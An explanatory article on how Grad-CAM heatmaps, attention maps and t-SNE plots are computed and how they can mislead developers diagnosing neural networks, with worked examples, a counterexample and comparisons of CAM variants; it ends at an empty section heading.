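# Grad-CAM, attention maps and t-SNE as tools for diagnosing neural networks, and how they mislead

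## What the three kinds of picture show and what they are used to claim

Grad-CAM, attention maps and t-SNE are three ways to picture what happens inside a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers fitted to example data. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a heatmap, or saliency map, which scores each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. An attention map shows how a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, mixes information between the words of a text. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) produces a scatter plot in which each dot is one input, and inputs that the network represents similarly tend to lie close together. When a model fails, or succeeds for reasons that seem doubtful, developers use these pictures to try to find out what it relied on and whether its training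 data is to blame.

### Two classifiers that score well

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained an image classifier to name which of three types of tumour appears in a brain MRI slice, using a public collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patients. It was right 93.6% of the time on patients whose scans it had not seen in training. That accuracy may not come from recognising tumours, because *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports high accuracy on such images even with no information about the tumour itself. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from its questioner.) The paper suggests that radiologists chose which slices of each scan to include, and that their choice carries a clue to the diagnosis.

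The text classifier comes from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which trained BERT, a small transformer, on about 269,000 online comments to flag the toxic ones. Average accuracy was 92.6%. The test comments were also divided into sixteen groups by whether they were toxic and which of eight demographic identities they mentioned, and accuracy in the worst group was 59%. A gap that wide suggests that the classifier had learned to associate the mere mention of certain identities with toxicity.

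A developer can't detect the problem from overall accuracy in either case. For the MRI scans, the developer could lay a heatmap over the slice and see whether the high scores fall on the tumour. For the comments, the developer could display the attention weights and see which words get the most weight, or plot several thousand comments with t-SNE and see whether they group by toxicity or by the identity they mention.

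### What the pictures are made from

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. A classifier ends by computing one number per class, called the class score or logit, and then converting these scores into probabilities. The MRI classifier has three class scores, one for each type of tumour.

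That classifier is a convolutional network. Its layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter, or channel, produces a grid of activations called a feature map, which has high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The feature map keeps the rough layout of the image, so one can stretch a heatmap made from feature maps over the original picture.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer, drawing on the other tokens in the text. An attention weight is the share that one token's representation contributes when a layer updates another token. Each layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel, each with its own weights. BERT has 144 heads (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*), so a single comment yields 144 attention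 maps before anyone averages them or selects among them.

An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input at some layer. BERT's embeddings have 768 entries, too many to plot directly, so researchers use t-SNE to reduce them to two dimensions.

Grad-CAM also needs gradients. A gradient measures how much an output, such as the class score for glioma, would change if some number earlier in the computation changed by a tiny amount. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists as one advantage of gradients that they can be computed from a trained network without modifying it. But someone who looks at a heatmap usually wants to know what would happen if the tumour were absent, which is a large change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient approximates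 the effect of a large change well only where the model is almost linear over the whole range of that change, and that ordinary training does nothing to make it so.

| Picture | Made from | What it displays | Covers | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | Feature maps, and gradients of one class score | A score for each region's importance to one class | One input | "The network looked at the tumour" |
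| Attention map | Attention weights of one head, or an average over several | How much each token contributes to the update of each other token | Usually one input | "These words decided the answer" |
| t-SNE plot | Embeddings from one layer | Which inputs have similar embeddings | A dataset | "The network has learned to tell the classes apart" |

Of the three, only Grad-CAM is computed for a particular class, so a developer can get different heatmaps for glioma and meningioma from the same slice. The network computes attention weights before any class score, and they don't show whether a token counts for or against the label "toxic". A t-SNE plot looks like a map of classes because the developer colours the dots by label after the algorithm has placed them.

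The claims in the table's last column go beyond what the displays show. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) used all three tools on models for software engineering. Their paper, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, describes t-SNE as a way to evaluate how well a model has learned to represent its inputs. This reading is common, and it requires inferring a network's ability from the arrangement of dots.

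### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

People praise heatmaps and attention maps for different qualities, and often confuse those qualities. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model used. Kadem and Zheng explain the difference through interventions. If an explanation is faithful, removing the parts it ranks as important should damage the model's performance, and removing the rest should have little effect. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a similar standard for images, where a faithful heatmap marks every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

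Neither property implies the other. If the MRI classifier does exploit the radiologists' choice of slice, a faithful heatmap would highlight ordinary anatomy far from the tumour. A doctor might well reject that heatmap as a bad one, even though it would be the most useful picture available.

The opposite case, plausible but unfaithful, is more dangerous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging demonstration in which a standard analysis found responses to emotional photographs in a dead fish. As one parallel, the paper cites an experiment in which researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, and some heatmap methods still produced maps that looked sensible. The randomized network had learned nothing about the object in the picture, so the maps looked convincing because of the image or the method.

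As a control, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) uses a map made without a classifier. The method subtracts a heavily blurred copy of a mammogram from a slightly blurred one and keeps only the positive values, which mark small spots that stand out from their surroundings. Lesions are often such spots, so the map could pass for an explanation of a network's output even though no network was involved.

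Localisation measures how well a heatmap overlaps the region that people have marked as relevant, and it is popular because it gives a number. Akter and colleagues used radiologists' outlines of each tumour and found that the hottest pixel of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline in only 27% of images. On average, 11% of the total heat was inside the outline. For pituitary tumours, the classifier was right about 95% of the time, but the hottest pixel was inside the outline in only 7% of cases. As the researchers themselves say, this is only a reason for suspicion. Poor overlap does not establish that the network used something other than the tumour, because the heatmap could be at fault.

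They then retrained the classifier with an added objective that rewards heatmaps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The hit rate rose to 36% and the share of heat inside the tumour to 18%, but tests of faithfulness showed no consistent improvement. The score got slightly worse, from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), in a deletion test, which tracks how the probability of the class falls as the highest-scored pixels are removed. It improved from 0.73 to 0.78 in a test that adds pixels back, and stayed at 0.57 in one that removes whole regions. These differences are small and come from one dataset and one random seed, but they don't support the idea that a heatmap explains the network better once it moves towards the tumour.

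*PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) reports that the hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the lesion in 510 of 519 skin images, and presents this as evidence that the network always focuses on the lesion and ignores distractions such as hair and ruler marks. But the network's task was to outline the lesion, so one would expect strong activations there anyway. Testing whether hair disturbs the outline would take a different experiment, such as adding hair to clean images and comparing the results.

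### Faults in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Examples are the choice of MRI slice and the mention of an identity in a comment. Shortcuts can predict labels surprisingly well. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) describes a simple classifier that used only word counts to predict which pieces of program code contained a security vulnerability. On BigVul, a widely used dataset, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 86%, within ten points of the best published systems. The paper notes that this does not prove the published systems rely on word counts. Preparing the data can also create a shortcut. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, the routine step of removing the skull from brain scans steered a classifier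 towards cues about volume.

Label noise means wrong labels, such as when an annotator marks a vulnerable function as safe. Shah and colleagues define it by a noise rate, the probability that a given label is wrong, and distinguish random errors from errors biased towards particular classes. Biased errors are probably harder to spot, since a model can learn them as though they were a rule.

Class imbalance means that one class far outnumbers another. Shah and colleagues treat a ratio of 60 to 40 as possibly acceptable and 75 to 25 as severe. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes an extreme case, a standard collection of semiconductor wafer maps in which about 85% of the 172,950 labelled images belong to the class without a defect pattern. A program that always answered "no defect" would be right about 85% of the time.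 Counting the labels is enough to find the imbalance, though a picture might help to show how it affected the model.

Concept drift is a change over time in P(Y | X), the probability of a label Y given an input X. It can happen even if the inputs look the same. A change in only the mix of inputs is called covariate shift. The two are hard to separate in practice. Shah and colleagues describe tools that detect duplicate bug reports, which researchers had mostly evaluated on data up to January 2014 and which did much worse on newer reports. They count this as drift, but a fall in accuracy would look much the same if developers had begun to report different kinds of bug.

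### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose a developer trains one MRI classifier on the original slices and another on randomly chosen slices, and the two produce different heatmaps. The most modest claim is that the heatmaps differ between the two models. Even that claim needs a baseline, because research cited by Madsen and colleagues found that models of indistinguishable accuracy gave contradictory explanations for the same input. The developer would therefore have to train several classifiers on each set of slices, changing only the random starting point, and check that the heatmaps differ more between the sets than within them.

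A stronger claim is that the model used this feature, which a picture alone cannot establish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts such claims by the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes association, intervention and what would have happened in a particular case. If a layer's activations can be used to predict whether a language model will refuse a request, the layer contains that information, but it may not compute the refusal. Similarly, tidy clusters in a t-SNE plot do not show that the model uses the information that separates them, since later layers may ignore it.

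Ravuru and Srivastava tested directly whether classifiers use the patterns found in their training data. Their test used a second task, in which the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" goes with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning that the odds of that label are almost three times as high when the word is present. They had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. Of ten patterns that were predictive in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. Neither model relied on one pattern with an odds ratio of 10. The method has limits, because a rewrite always changes something besides its target, though 94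 of 100 rewritten examples checked had kept the correct label. The results still show that correlation in the data can be a poor guide to what a model does.

The strongest claim is that a defect in the data caused the behaviour. Editing the inputs of a trained model cannot establish this, because it shows what the model relies on but not how it came to do so. The direct test is to repair the data, retrain with everything else unchanged, and see whether the behaviour goes away. BERT and RoBERTa show why this test is needed. Both learned the task from the same examples, which contained the same misleading patterns, but RoBERTa did not rely on three patterns for "contradiction" that BERT used. The defect in the data therefore cannot fully explain what BERT learned.

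## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM computes a heatmap with a short calculation on one layer of a trained network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed the method to work on almost any convolutional network without changing or retraining the network. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, but some of its steps discard information that a developer looking for a fault would want.

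### From a class score to a coloured picture

The network first processes the image (the forward pass), and the program stores the class scores and the feature maps of one layer, normally the last convolutional one. Selvaraju and colleagues expected that layer to offer the best compromise, because its channels respond to meaningful features such as parts of objects while its maps still keep the layout of the image. The developer then picks a class, say glioma, and the program works backwards from the glioma score to the stored maps to compute a gradient for every entry of every map.

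A layer may have hundreds of feature maps. Grad-CAM gives each one a single weight, the average of its gradients:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{i,j}}$$

Here $s$ is the score for the chosen class, $A^k$ is the feature map of channel $k$, $A^k_{i,j}$ is its value in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. The last fraction is the gradient. If the weight $\alpha_k$ is positive, more of the pattern that channel $k$ detects would, on average, raise the score.

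The heatmap $L$ is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, with negative values removed:

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

The heatmap has the same resolution as the feature maps. In VGG-16, a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues used throughout, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Software enlarges the grid by interpolation, rescales the values to between 0 and 1, and overlays them on the image as colours. The smooth contours therefore come from the interpolation. When the researchers used heatmaps to help train a second network to outline objects, it missed some bicycles, and they suspected that the grid was too coarse for such thin shapes.

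### A worked example

Suppose a network's last layer has only two feature maps, one that responds to fur and one that responds to floppy ears. For a certain photograph they are

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

so there is fur at the top left and a floppy ear at the bottom right. The network averages each map, which gives 1 and 0.5, and computes the score for "cat" by multiplying these averages by 2 and -1. The score is 2 - 0.5 = 1.5.

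Raising any entry of the fur map by one unit raises that map's average by a quarter, and so raises the score by 0.5. Raising any entry of the ear map by one unit lowers the score by 0.25. Each gradient is the same at all four positions, so averaging changes nothing, and the Grad-CAM weights are 0.5 and -0.25. The weighted sum is

$$0.5A^1-0.25A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Before ReLU, the map's entries add up to the score, 1.5, so the map fully accounts for how the last layer's activations produced it. The fur added 2 and the ear subtracted 0.5.

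### Why CAM gives the same map

The entries add up because of the way this network ends. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had already made use of this in class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. CAM needs a network that averages each of its last feature maps (global average pooling) and feeds the averages straight into a linear layer. Leaving aside any constant term, the score is then

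$$s=\sum_k w_k\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{i,j}\right)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k A^k_{i,j}\right)$$

where $w_k$ is the linear layer's weight for channel $k$ and the chosen class. Both sides contain the same terms in a different order. The innermost sum on the right gives one number for each position, and those numbers are the CAM heatmap. No gradients are necessary, since one can copy the weights from the network.

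Grad-CAM uses gradients to compute the same weights as CAM, divided by $Z$. Each entry of map $k$ is multiplied by $w_k/Z$ in the score, so the gradient at every entry is $w_k/Z$, and so is the average. In the example, CAM's map has 8 at the top left and -2 at the bottom right, four times the Grad-CAM values before ReLU. Rescaling for display removes that factor, which leaves ReLU as the only difference between the two methods.

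VGG-16 ends in several fully connected layers, so using CAM on it meant replacing those layers and retraining, which added about three percentage points to its classification error. Grad-CAM avoids that cost. The advantage matters less for many later designs: as Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, points out, ResNet, EfficientNet and other popular networks have global average pooling near the classifier anyway. If more complicated processing follows the chosen layer, the gradients can differ from one position to another. Grad-CAM averages those differences away, and its map need not add up to the score. (HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead.)

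### What ReLU hides

In the worked example, the floppy ear lowers the score for "cat", but ReLU turns its -0.5 into zero, so the heatmap is blank in that corner, as if the ear had no effect on the score. If the ear map had contained an 8 instead of a 2, the score for "cat" would have been 0, but the heatmap would have been identical.

Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU to remove negative values because they reasoned that those regions probably belong to other classes, and that a viewer wants to see what supports the chosen one. Without ReLU, they found that the error rate in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. That test measures how well a heatmap covers the object, so it supports using ReLU to find objects more strongly than using it to explain a decision. Cai argues that the map before ReLU should count as the original explanation, because some areas lower the score. A developer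 can also recover the areas that ReLU removes by reversing the sign of the gradients, a variant that Selvaraju and colleagues proposed to show which regions would change the network's decision.

Another version in the same test used the absolute values of the gradients and did slightly better than the standard one, at 58.19%. The researchers noted that its maps looked a bit worse, and that the test reveals little about how well a map distinguishes classes because most ImageNet images contain only one. How the maps looked and how well they localised objects both helped shape the method, but neither is the same as faithfulness.

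### Choosing the class

Zhou and colleagues made CAM heatmaps of one photograph for several classes. The map for "dome" highlighted the rounded upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Such differences are reassuring, but a heatmap for one class does not show why the network preferred that class to another.

Suppose the network in the example scores "dog" with weights of 2 and 1. The dog score is 2.5, so the network predicts "dog". Fur adds 2 to both scores, so the dog's one-point lead comes entirely from the ear. Yet the dog heatmap has 2 at the fur and 0.5 at the ear, and a viewer would conclude that fur decided the prediction. *Finer-CAM* (2025) identifies this problem in classes that look alike, such as related species, and removes shared features by comparing the target class with similar ones.

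Starting from the class's probability instead of its score has a similar effect. Cai proves that the resulting map, before ReLU, is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's map and those of the other classes. In the example, only the ear would remain. But the weights shrink towards zero as the network becomes certain. In one of Cai's images, the network recognised an axolotl with a probability above 1 - 10⁻¹⁵, and the ordinary heatmap highlighted the animal but the probability-based one did not.

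When a classifier makes a mistake, the developer must also choose whether to compute the heatmap for the predicted class or the correct one. Cai uses the predicted class, since the aim is to understand what the network did. When a network mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, the heatmap for "hammerhead" marked only the tail, which suggests where the confusion arose.

### Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap from any convolutional layer, but according to *Combi-CAM* (2026), people typically use only the last. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the heatmaps located objects steadily less well at earlier layers of VGG-16. In a 200-layer ResNet, the heatmaps located a cat and a dog throughout the last group of layers but failed in earlier groups, where the feature maps have a different resolution. Practice varies more in other kinds of network. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided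 Mamba-CNN Model* (2026) computes heatmaps at several layers of a network that outlines brain tumours in 3D scans. Because that network classifies every point separately, the calculation starts from the sum of the class's scores over a block of the scan.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens, may have no late convolutional layer to use. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) instead used a normalisation layer in the last block and rearranged its token activations into a grid. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. Cai tested Grad-CAM on Swin Transformers, which also work on patches, against a control that gave the feature maps random weights. At the normalisation layer just before pooling, masking the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted cut the smallest model's confidence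 by 39% on average, compared with 15% for the control. At the first normalisation layer of the last block, Grad-CAM did no better than random weights. A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret if the layer isn't reported, particularly for a transformer.

### Scaling the colours

Software usually rescales each heatmap separately because the highest values differ vastly between images, as *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) explains. The strongest cell becomes 1 and gets the hottest colour, whether its original value was 20 or 0.02. The colours therefore show which regions scored higher within one image, but not whether the network had stronger evidence in one image than in another.

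Min-max scaling can also distort the low end of the heatmap, because it subtracts the smallest value before dividing by the new maximum. Applying it to the example's cat map before ReLU gives the two empty corners a value of 0.2, although they contributed nothing. If the ear map contained an 8, they would get 0.5. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found the same effect in real CAM heatmaps, where a few very low values made almost the whole image look relevant. Grad-CAM's ReLU prevents this distortion by removing the negative values first.

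Kim and colleagues also showed that scaling can reverse a comparison between methods. On bird photographs, CAM with min-max scaling got a localisation score of 61.1, and a version whose training hides random patches of each image got 60.6. With a scale that cuts off the lowest values, CAM scored 64.3 and the patch-hiding version 67.9. The cutoff above which a cell counts as "highlighted" is also a choice. Zhou and colleagues set it at 20% of the maximum and Selvaraju and colleagues at 15%, and *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) warns that a fixed cutoff can make a method seem to improve when its maps are no better.

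### Guided Grad-CAM

A coarse heatmap can show that the cat region matters for "tiger cat" but not whether the stripes do. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined the heatmap with guided backpropagation, an older method that traces gradients back to the pixels. At each ReLU, guided backpropagation passes a gradient back only where both the gradient and the activation are positive. It produces sharp pictures of edges and textures, but the pictures for "cat" and "dog" are almost indistinguishable.

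Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the picture produced by guided backpropagation. In a photo of a dog and a tiger cat, the result for "tiger cat" keeps the cat's stripes and removes the dog. The heatmap selects the region for the class, but the fine detail comes from the guided backpropagation picture, which hardly changes with the class. Crisp stripes are therefore weak evidence that the network used stripes to tell a tiger cat from another kind of cat.

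### The evidence from 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether Grad-CAM could find objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They drew a box around the largest highlighted area and compared it with a box drawn by people. With VGG-16, the top-1 localisation error, which considers only the network's first guess at the class, was 56.51% for Grad-CAM, 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for an earlier gradient method. Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM came from leaving the classifier intact, because a wrong class counts as an error and the retrained network that CAM needed was worse at classification. Among images that each network classified correctly, the box was right about 62% of the time for Grad-CAM and 64% for CAM.

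To test faithfulness, the researchers covered patches of an image one at a time and recorded how the class score changed. They then compared this occlusion map with the heatmap by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the patches in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 images, the average correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods, but a correlation of 0.254 is still low, which makes the heatmap a poor substitute for covering the patches. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, since its maps change with the size of the patch.

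Two studies tested what online workers could learn from the pictures. In one, 43 workers saw pictures made for one of two objects in a photograph and had to say which object. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation, where guessing would give 50%.

In the other study, 54 workers compared pictures from VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, and rated which network seemed more reliable, from -2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. Viewers favoured the better network, but most of that preference was present without Grad-CAM, and they may just have liked tidier pictures. The study also used only images that both networks had classified correctly, and it did not test whether viewers could spot a network that was right for the wrong reason.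 The paper's only evidence on that question was one example, a classifier that had learned to tell doctors from nurses by face and hairstyle.

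## Why Grad-CAM can highlight regions the network did not use

Averaging the gradients caused no error in the worked example above because the gradient was the same at every position of a feature map. In networks that treat positions differently, the average can misrepresent the gradient at the one position that matters. Grad-CAM therefore does not always highlight the regions that most strongly influence a model's decision, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, describes it as doing so. A network with four positions is enough to demonstrate the failure.

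### A counterexample with four cells

Keep the two feature maps from before, with fur at the top left and a floppy ear at the bottom right:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

This time the network does not average each map. It passes all eight numbers to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position of every map. The score is a plain weighted sum, so each weight is also the gradient at its position. Suppose the gradients for "cat" are

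$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 4, and all of it comes from the fur at the top left. The network multiplies the ear by zero, so the score would be the same if the ear were missing.

Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each map, which gives weights of -0.5 for fur and 0.75 for ears. Its weighted sum is

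$$-0.5A^1+0.75A^2=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

ReLU then turns the -2 into zero. The resulting heatmap is blank at the only place that contributed to the score, and its single highlight, 1.5, is on the ear, which the network did not use. Rescaling then gives the ear the hottest colour. Even before ReLU, the entries add up to -0.5, not to the score of 4.

The fur map gets a negative weight because fur would lower the cat score at three of the four positions. In this photograph, the fur is at the fourth position, where it raises the score. Because the weight is an average over all four positions, it includes the network's sensitivity to fur in places where there is none, and loses the information about where fur raises the score.

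The numbers are invented, but weights could plausibly depend on position in any task where position matters. A network trained on chest scans could learn that a bright spot in the lungs is a sign of disease but one at the shoulder is irrelevant. Grad-CAM would give bright spots the same weight in both places.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified the averaging step as the fault and left it out. Their method multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, and only then adds up the channels:

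$$H=\sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entries in the same position. In the example, HiResCAM gives 4 at the top left and zero everywhere else, which matches how the network computed its score.

HiResCAM's guarantee covers networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds straight into one fully connected layer. Such a network's score is a sum of weights times activations, plus a constant. The gradients are those weights, so HiResCAM's map contains the same terms the network adds up. A positive value at a position means the activations there raised the score, and the map's values add up to the score minus the constant.

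HiResCAM produces the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM when the network averages each feature map before its final fully connected layer, as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet do. A developer who applies Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet therefore does not have the problem in the counterexample. Draelos and Carin's proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, for either Grad-CAM or HiResCAM. It also does not cover maps computed at earlier layers.

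"Used" here also covers only features that are present, so a HiResCAM map does not show when a network relies on something being absent. The fur map has a gradient of -1 in its three empty cells, so fur in any of them would have lowered the score. HiResCAM still gives those cells zero, because an activation of zero adds nothing to the sum.

### How different the two maps are in practice

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. They modified a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer without averaging, because the two methods would otherwise have produced identical maps. For each class, they measured the average distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each method's map and the true contributions. For Grad-CAM, it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both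 in the ResNet. For HiResCAM, it was zero for every class, as the proof guarantees.

Grad-CAM scored higher than HiResCAM on localisation. The researchers measured how well the maps matched outlines of the objects by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. The average was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM in the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% in the DenseNet.

Draelos and Carin also showed online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps and collected 3,750 judgements. For most classes, the workers more often picked Grad-CAM's highlight as bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM's map more focused in 80% of comparisons and HiResCAM's in 13%. Grad-CAM thus tended to look more convincing, even though it was provably less accurate about what these networks used. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM highlights a larger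 area because it overemphasizes certain feature maps, which happen to cover more of the object.

The HiResCAM paper concludes that overlap with an object's outline should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. It says overlap can reveal something about the network once the explanation method is known to be faithful, and it interprets HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that the tested networks relied partly on backgrounds. That inference is weaker, because a map confined to a dog's face would also overlap poorly with the outline of the whole dog, and the paper mentions that classifiers tend to focus on small, distinctive parts.

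Grad-CAM's errors can hide a shortcut that the network used or suggest one that it didn't use. As an example of the first, Grad-CAM gave the impression that the network had recognised a potted plant in a photograph from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had contributed. As an example of the second, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities in two chest CT examples, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either error happens.

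### A network that cannot see part of the image

A direct way to catch a heatmap in error is to build a network that cannot use part of the image and check whether the heatmap lights up there. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, did this first on paper and then with a trained network. (They published a short version, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, at the IJCAI conference in 2025.)

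Their theorem is about a small network at initialisation, when its weights are still random. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the highest value in each block of cells, and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are all zero, so nothing there can affect the score. The filters and the remaining weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at row $i$ and column $j$ satisfies

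$$\mathbb{E}[L_{i,j}]\ \geq\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\,\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

where the feature maps measure $h$ by $w$ before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after it, and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the overall brightness of the patch of image under that position. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black. It contains nothing about whether the patch lies in the half that the network can use, so on average Grad-CAM highlights any place where there is something to see.

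This result is partly due to ReLU. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so before ReLU the value at a given position is equally likely to be above or below zero. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves a positive average. A given position in the unused half is therefore highlighted in about half of random networks. HiResCAM would leave that half blank in all of them, because the gradients there are zero.

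Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is limited because it covers untrained networks with a single linear layer, but they argue that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. However, ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, so it cannot give different weights to the upper and lower halves, and the theorem does not apply to ResNet.

The experiment used a trained version of VGG-16 without its last pooling step, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. The researchers fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows of these maps to the first fully connected layer, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, could not influence the output. The network still named the right ImageNet class 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% without this restriction. The upper part of the picture is mostly sufficient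 because photographers usually put their subject in the middle.

The researchers then made two sets of images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one photograph to the bottom strip of another photograph of the same kind of animal. The seam in these images is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the result so that one of them was mostly in the unseen strip.

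Their score takes the square root of the summed squares of the heatmap's values in the unseen strip, divides it by the same quantity for the whole heatmap, and multiplies by 100. The score should be zero. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of each map | 22.7 | 21.6 |
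| Grad-CAM++ | As above, with second and third derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, rescaled by the activations | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| ScoreCAM | Score when the map serves as a mask on the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | Fall in the score when the map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights chosen to maximise the score of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern that the maps share, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
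| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at every position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted regions the network could not use. ScoreCAM and AblationCAM rerun the network with something changed instead of using gradients, but they still give each feature map a single weight. If setting a map to zero lowers the score because of the animal at the top of the image, that weight also highlights the animal at the bottom. Grad-CAM++ did worse than the original Grad-CAM, although *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) says it has better localisation.

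The scores probably overstate the problem for ordinary photographs. Every test image has an animal of the predicted class in the strip the network cannot see, and a method that gives each feature map a single weight is most likely to fail in that case. Also, few real networks completely ignore a fixed part of the image. The experiment still shows that, in a reasonably accurate network, Grad-CAM can precisely highlight a recognisable animal that had no effect on the prediction.

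### Wide cells and blurred borders

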